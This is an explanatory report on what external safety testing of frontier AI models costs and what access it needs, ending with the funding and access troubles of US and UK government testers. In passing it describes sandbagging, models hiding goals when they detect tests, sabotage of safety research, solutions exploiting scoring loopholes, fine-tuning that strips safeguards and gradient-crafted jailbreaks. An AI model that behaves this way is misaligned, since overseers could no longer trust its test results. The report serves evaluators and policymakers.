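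The first of these trends is the change in cost from a leading 2024 model to a small, cheap 2025 model that gets the same score. The second is the change in cost from the leading model of 2024 to the leading model of 2025, which is often larger and writes much more reasoning before it answers. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the record score costs ten times as much as before.

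They estimated the first trend with a regression, a method for separating the effects of several variables:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

Here *price* is the cost of running a model through the benchmark once, and *score* is the share of questions it gets right. The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. If β₂ is −1.67, for instance, the price after a year is e^(−1.67), or about 0.19, times what it was, a 5.3-fold fall.

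The token counts came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs. The prices, which covered April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models (90 per cent interval) | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
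|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 53 | 3.8× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 42 | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | 13 | 1.6× |

The software result is the most relevant to agent evaluations, but it is also the weakest. A factor below 1 means a rise, so the data are compatible with a rising price. The main analysis also leaves out new models that cost more and score no better, which tilts the result towards falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute the slower fall among all models to developers also working on other goals, such as speed. Both explanations could be right.

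The estimate for frontier models is based on even less evidence, with seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. Costs at the frontier clearly rose, but the factor of 3 to 18 is a rough description of a handful of releases. The data record what companies charged, so some of the changes reflect competition and profit margins.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a newer study from Epoch AI, estimated a faster fall, with the cost of a given level of performance dropping by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That rate is within the AIME interval and slightly above the GPQA Diamond interval. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Roodman covered five benchmarks, including games such as chess, and a period that began earlier and ended later. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that prices fell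 unusually fast in the technology's first years, which their data do not cover.

Epoch AI had previously reported that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That measure does not account for the extra tokens that newer reasoning models generate. Evaluators pay for every token, so the cost of a whole benchmark run is a better measure for them.

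Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could answer 75 per cent of GPQA Diamond correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The bill for a 200-question exam would drop from $60 to 8 cents. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. A low price for exam questions also doesn't guarantee a low price for work as an agent. In EarthVerse, Luna cost $381 and scored 36, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44 and scored 74, though the two ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference.

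Falling prices do little to help an outside tester who has to examine each new frontier model, but they help more with testing for older abilities. If a leading model could assist with a cyberattack last year, a regulator can now check fairly cheaply whether small open-weight models can too. The same fall in price helps anyone who wants to carry out the attack.

### Asking fewer questions

Testers can also cut the number of tasks. This works very well for static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once. Stanford's HELM, released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models across 42 kinds of test. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues later showed that 100 to 200 times less compute would have produced nearly the same ranking. tinyBenchmarks cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2 per cent.

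The method behind tinyBenchmarks, item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. It describes each question by its difficulty and by how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help to rank them. The tester can use earlier models' answers to identify the informative questions, then drop most of the others.

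Agent benchmarks allow much smaller savings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applies the same idea, proposing that new agents be tested only on tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of past attempts had solved. These tasks separate agents best because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when p is 0.95. Across eight benchmarks, this filter removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and kept the rankings mostly intact. That cuts the cost of an evaluation by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3, which Hugging Face gives as 2 to 3.5.

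One reason for the difference is that agent benchmarks are small to begin with, often a few hundred tasks or fewer, so they contain less repetition. Each task is also a long series of steps with an uncertain result, so the tester needs many results to average out the noise. The scaffold also affects which tasks are hard, which makes past results a less reliable guide. Ndzomga found that predictions of an agent's score got worse with unfamiliar scaffolds, while predictions of its rank stayed stable.

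This is a serious drawback for safety testing, because a regulator usually wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, and that depends on its actual score, not its rank. The filter also discards the tasks that earlier agents almost always failed, which is where a new ability would first show up. Safety tests therefore need a different way to cut costs than leaderboards do.

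Hugging Face found no general way to cut the number of runs for tests that involve training models. Testers can set tighter limits on time or hardware, but then they measure something narrower.

### Stopping a run early

EarlyEval, a method from Shi and colleagues, saves money within each task. They noticed that an agent's success or failure is often obvious long before the agent stops. In one software task, the agent made the only necessary change at step 23 but kept testing until step 45.

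Shi and colleagues took records of earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark, cut each one off after every step, and trained two small statistical models on the partial runs. One model estimates the chance that the agent will succeed and the other the chance that it will fail, based on signs such as repeated edits, error messages and the text of recent actions. When either estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted result. The models run in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, so they add almost nothing to the cost of testing.

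On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95 per cent, EarlyEval stopped about 35 per cent of runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95 per cent of those. It saved 26 per cent of the steps and 33 per cent of the input tokens, and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A threshold of 75 per cent would have saved 63 per cent of the steps, but raised the average error to 4.1 points. Across the study's three benchmarks, the recommended settings saved 13 to 26 per cent of steps and up to 44 per cent of input tokens.

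A tester can combine this with a smaller set of tasks. If the savings multiplied, Ndzomga's largest cut and EarlyEval's savings on SWE-bench Verified would reduce the bill to about a fifth. The real saving would probably be smaller, because results are hardest to predict for tasks of middling difficulty.

EarlyEval can also underestimate frontier models. Outside SWE-bench Verified, it was much better at predicting failure than success, so most of the savings came from stopping runs it expected to fail. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it lowered the scores of the three best agents by between 1.2 and 4.6 points when it had no earlier runs of their underlying models to learn from. A stronger model may recover from problems that earlier models could not, and EarlyEval would sometimes stop the run before that happened. For a test of dangerous abilities, it would be safer to let runs that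 seem likely to fail continue to the end, and to stop only those that have clearly succeeded.

### Sharing the raw results

Different groups often pay for the same test. A developer runs a benchmark, a university group partly repeats it, an auditor runs it again, and a journalist checks a few results. Most of them publish a single score without the prompts, the scaffold or the record of each attempt, so the next group can't reuse the work.

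Hugging Face recommends that evaluators publish their full records in a common format. One such format, Every Eval Ever, comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers. It includes software that converts logs from several popular testing tools, and the coalition keeps a public collection of results on Hugging Face's site. If a group published its complete $9,500 PaperBench run, others could study the same attempts for free and spend their money on new variations.

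Hugging Face also argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This seems too strong, because using every result twice would halve the total bill, and Ndzomga's filter alone can save more than half on some benchmarks. Sharing has an advantage for tests that train models, because nobody knows how to shorten those tests. Sharing also makes the shortening methods possible, since Ndzomga needed past pass rates and Shi and colleagues needed more than 21,000 records of earlier runs.

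Outsiders can also use full records to catch mistakes. Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each model on each task and found that 16 of the 252 solutions exploited loopholes in the scoring. A reader who saw only the final scores would have counted them as successes.

But a shared archive contains nothing about a model on the day it appears, when a safety test is most useful. The tester, a government or the developer has to pay for the first set of runs. If the developer supplies the records, outsiders can check the scoring but still have to trust that the developer published every attempt. Some records also have to stay private. A full log of a successful cyberattack could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the next model's training data, which is why Srivastava keeps 303 of the 1,014 CFAgentBench tasks secret.

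## Which tests need the model's weights or hardware of one's own?

Nearly all the tests priced above work through an API, so the tester needs neither the weights nor any AI chips. To answer some safety questions, though, testers need to examine the model's internal calculations, or change the model and see how its behaviour responds. Both require hardware that holds the weights, but that hardware can belong to the developer, so a tester could run many of these tests without their own copy of the model or their own cluster.

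Researchers describe access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs, as with an ordinary API. White-box access covers everything inside the model: its weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each number would affect the result). Grey-box access lies in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which means documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

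The compute figures below are rough estimates. Those for fine-tuning and inspection assume a model with a trillion weights.

| Test | What it can reveal | Access | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and agent tasks | Abilities and faults that some prompt brings out | Ordinary API | None of the tester's own |
| The same, with reasoning traces or safeguards removed | Whether a model refused, failed or held back | Special API | None of the tester's own |
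| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training has suppressed | Fine-tuning API or weights | From about 16 H100s to about 200 |
| Inspection | Information the model holds but doesn't express | Activations, often gradients | About 16 H100s |
| Retraining | Which data or training step caused a behaviour | Training data, code, earlier versions | From about $400 to millions of dollars |

### What questions alone can establish

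Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied only on an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, did. Interviewees thought they could still do plenty of evaluation work with inputs and outputs alone, though one doctoral student complained about the fees for enough runs to get statistically sound results. But seven interviewees, all academics, said they chose projects according to the access they had. The papers came from five AI organisations and from work that cited them, so they may not represent academic research as a whole.

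*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. The same black-box test also works on models of any design. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, evaluators can confirm it has that ability without examining its activations.

A failure is much harder to interpret. A better prompt might have worked, and testers can't tell which part of the system responded. Commercial products usually have filters around the model, so a refusal could come from a filter, the model's safety training or its inability to do the task.

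### Reasoning traces and models without safeguards

Developers can resolve much of this ambiguity by giving testers versions of the model with fewer protections. A "helpful-only" model, for example, has not had the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could first develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each layer of defence.

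Reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate reasoning, help evaluators study sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it could. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* attributes much of the current knowledge about sandbagging to these traces. They are an imperfect guide, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. IAPS also warns that competition could push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read.

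Testers don't always get a model's reasoning traces. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI lab. They had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Good behaviour by GPT-5 is therefore weaker evidence, since the testers could see what it did but had less information about why.

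Neither kind of access requires the tester to have hardware. The tester needs only the developer's agreement, which the developer can withdraw. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the institute a chance to test it first.

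### Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. A tester who fine-tunes a model this way can better estimate what it could do for someone who stole the weights, or for a customer whom the developer allows to fine-tune it.

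If the developer offers fine-tuning through an API, the tester again needs no chips. Otherwise the main constraint is memory. A trillion weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes if each occupies one byte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers with eight H100s each. The least demanding kind of fine-tuning needs little more hardware than running the model, because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A common set-up for training all the weights stores about 16 bytes for each, because it also keeps the gradient and running averages of earlier gradients. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or the memory of about 200 H100s.

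### Looking inside the model

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the tester could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but a different set of questions might give a different result. Casper and colleagues suggest training a probe, a small program that predicts the user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence than finding no difference in the answers, though a better probe might still succeed. If a probe does work, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

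White-box access also makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures. A program can use gradients to calculate which change to a prompt would bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. Calculating gradients roughly triples the compute for each attempt, but the search is much more efficient. Probes take little compute because the model only has to process each text once.

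The need for such methods has grown because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this undermines black-box tests for deception in particular. Apollo's business is evaluating models and it would benefit from wider access, but the argument is sound, because the answers of a model that hides a goal during every test look the same as those of a model that never had the goal.

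*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the same argument about laws and guidelines that expect evidence of such properties. It cites an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Those results would be impressive for a model that often deceives, but if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the probes would raise about ten false alarms for each deception they caught.

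Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden goals. Some of its more ambitious tools do worse than simple probes. Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of questions can't guarantee safety, but white-box access can't currently guarantee it either. It gives testers more ways to find a problem, and somewhat better evidence of safety when they find none.

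### Retraining a model to find a cause

To find out whether certain training examples made a model deceptive, the cleanest experiment is to train two models that differ only in those examples. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. With H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed and $2.50 an hour, one run costs roughly:

- for a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 83 chip-hours and $210;
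- for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 410,000 chip-hours and $1 million.

The comparison needs at least two runs, so these prices at least double. A university can afford the small experiment, but its result may not apply to a frontier model. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. Repeating the experiment at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and only this type of test would require the tester to have something like a developer's cluster.

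Outsiders can learn some of the same things from versions of the model that the developer saved during training, or from a family of models that differ in one known respect. Sometimes outsiders only need information about the model. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way. The developer could have prevented the mistake by disclosing how it trained the model.

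### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access, including reasoning traces, versions without safeguards and basic information about the model.
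- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, more detail about the developer's tests, and the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Testers can use these probabilities to estimate how often a behaviour occurs from fewer runs.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, details of the training data and the developer's complete test reports.

Each level gives testers at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues present AL1 as the minimum under the code, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

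*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute paper, uses the same three levels but defines them differently. It places raw reasoning traces and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. The meaning of "grey-box" varies too, since Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning and Casper and colleagues do not. A test report should therefore list exactly what the testers could do.

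Brundage and colleagues classify audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence the conclusions deserve. The levels cover the company as well as its models. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates, and the dates for the upper levels depend on large investments soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could catch | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
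| AAL-1 | Weeks | Black-box, several versions | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box for all models, records of compute use | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
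| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware, weights and data, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Compute seems to be a minor part of the cost of an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level. The $40,000 that HAL spent on testing nine models would be about 13 per cent of the cost of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. Most of the rest presumably pays for labour.

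### Why developers refuse, and what they could offer instead

Developers have a serious security argument for keeping the weights to themselves, because anyone who copies them has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and the ability to change them as the most dangerous access overall. The ratings are expert judgements from a project that Google supported, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

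The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to send out copies of a model, but a weaker reason to refuse white-box tests, because testers can work on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The tester submits a program, the developer's system runs it on the real model, and only the results come back. Bucknall and Trager recommended a similar "research API" that would allow fine-tuning and keep model versions stable so that others could repeat an experiment. Such a service could still leak secrets, because someone with enough of the right internal values can reconstruct parts of the model. The developer would have to limit what leaves the system, and testers would need a way to appeal if those limits were too strict.

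Testers could also work on the developer's premises, in a secure room with monitored computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Working on-site gives testers more freedom than an API, but it takes up the developer's staff and chips. Some developers worry that testers would carry secrets to rivals, though the developers' own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

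On-site work doesn't protect the tester's secrets, however. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one where the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private.

Secure enclaves could solve this. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that uses encryption to hide data from everyone outside it, including the machine's owner. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only agreed results come out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining enclaves with a standard interface for studying a model's internal signals and a checkpoint that limits how much information leaves. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried enclaves on H100s with software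 from OpenMined, a non-profit, but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Another proposal is a secure cluster run by a government.

### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Anyone can fine-tune or inspect an open-weight model without permission. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 10 of the 18 academic papers used only such models. At the time, open-weight models were a poor substitute for frontier models. One interviewee called the best ones "borderline viable" and still much worse than the frontier, and another saw little point in studying how a model performs a task it can barely do.

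The further an open model trails the frontier, the less well it can stand in for a closed one in tests. If an open model can carry out a particular cyberattack, the best closed models probably can too, unless safeguards prevent it. But a closed model might succeed where the open one fails, so a regulator who tested only open models would tend to discover a new danger late, once the open models had caught up. The delay could differ between cyberattacks, biology and other fields.

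Researchers can also use open models to develop methods for testing closed ones. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had crafted using gradients from open models. An attack or a test for deception that works on an open model may not work on a closed one, so researchers still have to try it there.

Open models are least useful for questions about a particular closed model's tendencies or safeguards. Two models with the same cybersecurity score may have been trained differently, so one might sabotage its user's work even if the other doesn't. The open model also lacks the closed model's filters. Access to the weights doesn't usually include the training data, so outsiders may still be unable to trace a behaviour to its source.

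The hardware is affordable by comparison. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, the 16 H100s that hold a trillion-weight model cost $40 an hour, or about $27,000 for four weeks. The price doubles if each weight takes two bytes, and rises further if the tester runs several copies to finish sooner. A tester who only needs the model's answers can avoid most of this cost by using a company that hosts the model and charges by the token, as in CFAgentBench, where the open models cost less than $3 each. Changing all the weights is harder, because the 200 H100s would cost $12,000 a day and the tester would also need fast connections between them and engineers who can run a cluster of that size.

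## What limits government testers: computers, money, staff or access?

Almost any government could afford the 16 H100s that hold a trillion-weight model, so something else usually limits its testers. The binding limit is the shortage that, if fixed, would lead to more or better tests. More chips don't help a team that has no model to test, and access to a model doesn't help much if nobody has time to test it.

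Government testers in the United States and Britain face different shortages. The US centre is a small part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AI Security Institute.

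| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year (November 2026) | £66 million a year (before September 2026) |
| Technical staff | Money for about 22 people of all kinds (estimate for November 2026) | More than 100 (July 2026) |
| Compute | About $0.7 million a year (same estimate) | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion (before September 2026) |
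| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers (late 2026) | Voluntary agreements, with an interruption in autumn 2026 |
| Power to compel access | None in its published remit (late 2026) | None (November 2026) |

The British budget and compute figures come from the AI Security Institute's website. They are undated but probably predate September 2026, because the site still listed Adam Beaumont as interim director and Henry de Zoete was director by then. The £1.5 billion is the total value of national computing programmes that the institute shares with other users. The staff figure comes from the institute's parent government department, DSIT (2026), which also reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The American staff and compute estimates are based on a cost model discussed below.

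According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the US centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The European Union's AI Office has a legal power that both of these bodies lack. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the European Commission can request access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. The office still needs staff who can run the tests.

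### Why the US budget has two figures

IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank that wants Congress to expand the centre. It put the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress had appropriated $10 million, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving government technology. The loan covered two fiscal years, so IFP counted half of it:

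- $10 million appropriation + ($10 million loan ÷ 2) = $15 million.

Both figures can be right, because they also describe different times. The 2026 fiscal year and the loan period both ended on 30 September, so $10 million was the better figure by November unless the centre had some of the earlier money left. The agreement that Federal Budget IQ quotes gives the centre "up to" $10 million, so the actual amount may be lower. The same agreement sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's wider AI research, so the centre accounts for only a small part of NIST's AI spending.

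For 2027 the administration requested $27 million, an $11 million base plus $16 million for faster tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. Congress had not decided on the request by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee's Democrats object that the bill cuts research at NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is friendlier in tone and promises support for NIST's work on AI.

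The government is running on a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep agencies' spending close to the previous year's level, so the centre probably can't use the extra $16 million yet.

A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation allows later spending but doesn't provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed lifting the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts"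 the centre could hire, but withdrew that too. If the cap stays, it could prevent the centre from hiring testers even when it has the money.

### How much compute would a well-funded centre need?

To answer Obernolte's question, IFP listed the tasks the administration had given the centre, estimated how many people each would take, and compared the result with staffing at similar bodies. By its estimate, a limited centre, able to run basic tests and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. One that could do everything on the list would cost up to $84 million.

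IFP adds 10 per cent to the cost of staff for overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that sum for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for compute. The compute in the larger plan therefore comes to:

- $84 million ÷ 1.18 = $71.2 million for staff and overheads.
- $71.2 million × 0.08 = $5.7 million for compute.

Compute is just under 7 per cent of the total. Staff would cost $64.7 million, enough for about 184 people at IFP's rate of roughly $350,000 each. IFP calculates that rate by taking a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal pay scale, and multiplying it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. Split the same way, the present $10 million would pay for 22 people and $0.7 million of compute.

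The published parts of the budget fit this total fairly well. IFP's four groups of tasks add up to $52.0 million, which leaves $12.7 million for managers and support staff. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker. Even at six, support staff would cost only about $8.7 million. The ratio may apply to several support teams separately, which would explain the difference. If it doesn't, the compute budget falls to $5.3 million, so the estimate of about $6 million holds either way.

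The more serious problem is that the 8 per cent ties compute to the size of the staff, when IFP could have estimated it from the number of models, tests and attempts. If every test became ten times as expensive, the formula would still give $5.7 million. The model assumes a small compute budget, so it can't be used to prove that compute isn't the binding limit.

The prices of actual tests are a better check. With $5.7 million, the centre could pay for about 140 of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 rounds, or 17 if it ran every task eight times. Alternatively, it could spend about $4.4 million to rent 200 H100s for a year, enough to fine-tune all the weights of a trillion-weight model, leaving more than $1 million. The $5.7 million seems a reasonable allowance for 2026, though the centre couldn't do everything at once.

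It may not stay reasonable for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark at least tripled each year. After two more years at that rate, the same money would pay for about two repeated rounds instead of 17. But even if compute cost three times as much as IFP assumes, the centre's total budget would rise from $84 million to about $95 million, and it would still spend almost four times as much on staff as on computing.

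At the present budget, $0.7 million would cover only two rounds of the leaderboard's tests with eight attempts at each task. The US centre is therefore quite likely short of compute, but only because it is short of money in general. Twenty-two people also have to build the tests and check the results. Evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, according to IFP, and extra chips would produce more pages to read.

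The centre also has problems that a bigger budget might not fix. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a well-funded centre that can't publish its results would be useful to the government but not to others who depend on independent tests.

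### What testers say is going wrong

Professional model testers describe three problems in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Larger cybersecurity tests use so much computing that some are becoming too expensive to build. Several testers often have to share one connection to a model, with a cap on how much they can send. Some testers now have days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks.

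Only the first is clearly a compute shortage that more money could fix. Axios doesn't report what these tests cost, but the complaint is consistent with the rising cost of running the newest models.

A cap on requests can limit even a tester who has enough money. Suppose that a developer's system accepts 200,000 tokens a minute and four testers share it equally. Each can use 50,000 tokens a minute, or 72 million a day. One pass of EarthVerse, the natural disaster benchmark, took about 65 million tokens with Claude Fable 5, so at this rate one pass would take most of a day and eight would take more than a week. The eight passes would cost roughly $6,400, at $800 each, but a tester with only five days couldn't finish them even with a larger budget.

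The developer may have set the cap because its own chips are busy. A supercomputer owned by the tester wouldn't relieve that shortage, because the model doesn't run on it.

The effect of short testing periods is easiest to see in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes how the institute planned its tests in its first year. It had three tiers:

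- Light tests were automatic and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The institute had little confidence that they would bring out a model's full abilities.
- Standard tests took one to two weeks. Staff adapted prompts and tools to the particular model, invented new attacks and brought in some outside experts.
- Elevated tests could take several weeks. They included extensive work by experts and sometimes human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the AI and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

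A worrying result at one tier was supposed to trigger the next, so a dangerous model would need the most time. If the developer allows only a few days, testers may find a warning sign but have no time to follow it up. More computing could shorten the automatic tests, but it would save little time for an expert who has to think of an attack or a volunteer who has to spend a day in a laboratory. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and may test faster now, but the tests have also become longer and harder.

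Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, thinks the short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks are all "downstream" of companies giving outsiders access voluntarily. Because access is voluntary, he says, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester can't insist on another week or a private connection if the company can choose someone else next time.

He is convincing on time and connections, since a developer could improve both with a decision and some of its own chips. He is less convincing on the price of tests. A company that had to cooperate could be made to pay for the tokens, but the tests could still be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal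 said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. That is more than the price of a whole round of the leaderboard's tests.

A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill for future access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer, even if nobody asks for a change to the report. The tester can state how short its testing period was, but readers have no way to see a criticism it decided to leave out.

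### Seventeen days without early access

In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute lost early access to new American models but kept its other resources, so its case is close to a natural experiment on whether access matters separately from money and compute.

Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of early testing for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1, Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The institute would not get to test the new models, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's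 AI Security Institute*.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the official reason, which was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access.

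The 17 days are the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the reversal. Anthropic may have had its own reasons, but a senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The reversal also only permitted the companies to share their models, and they may not have done so.

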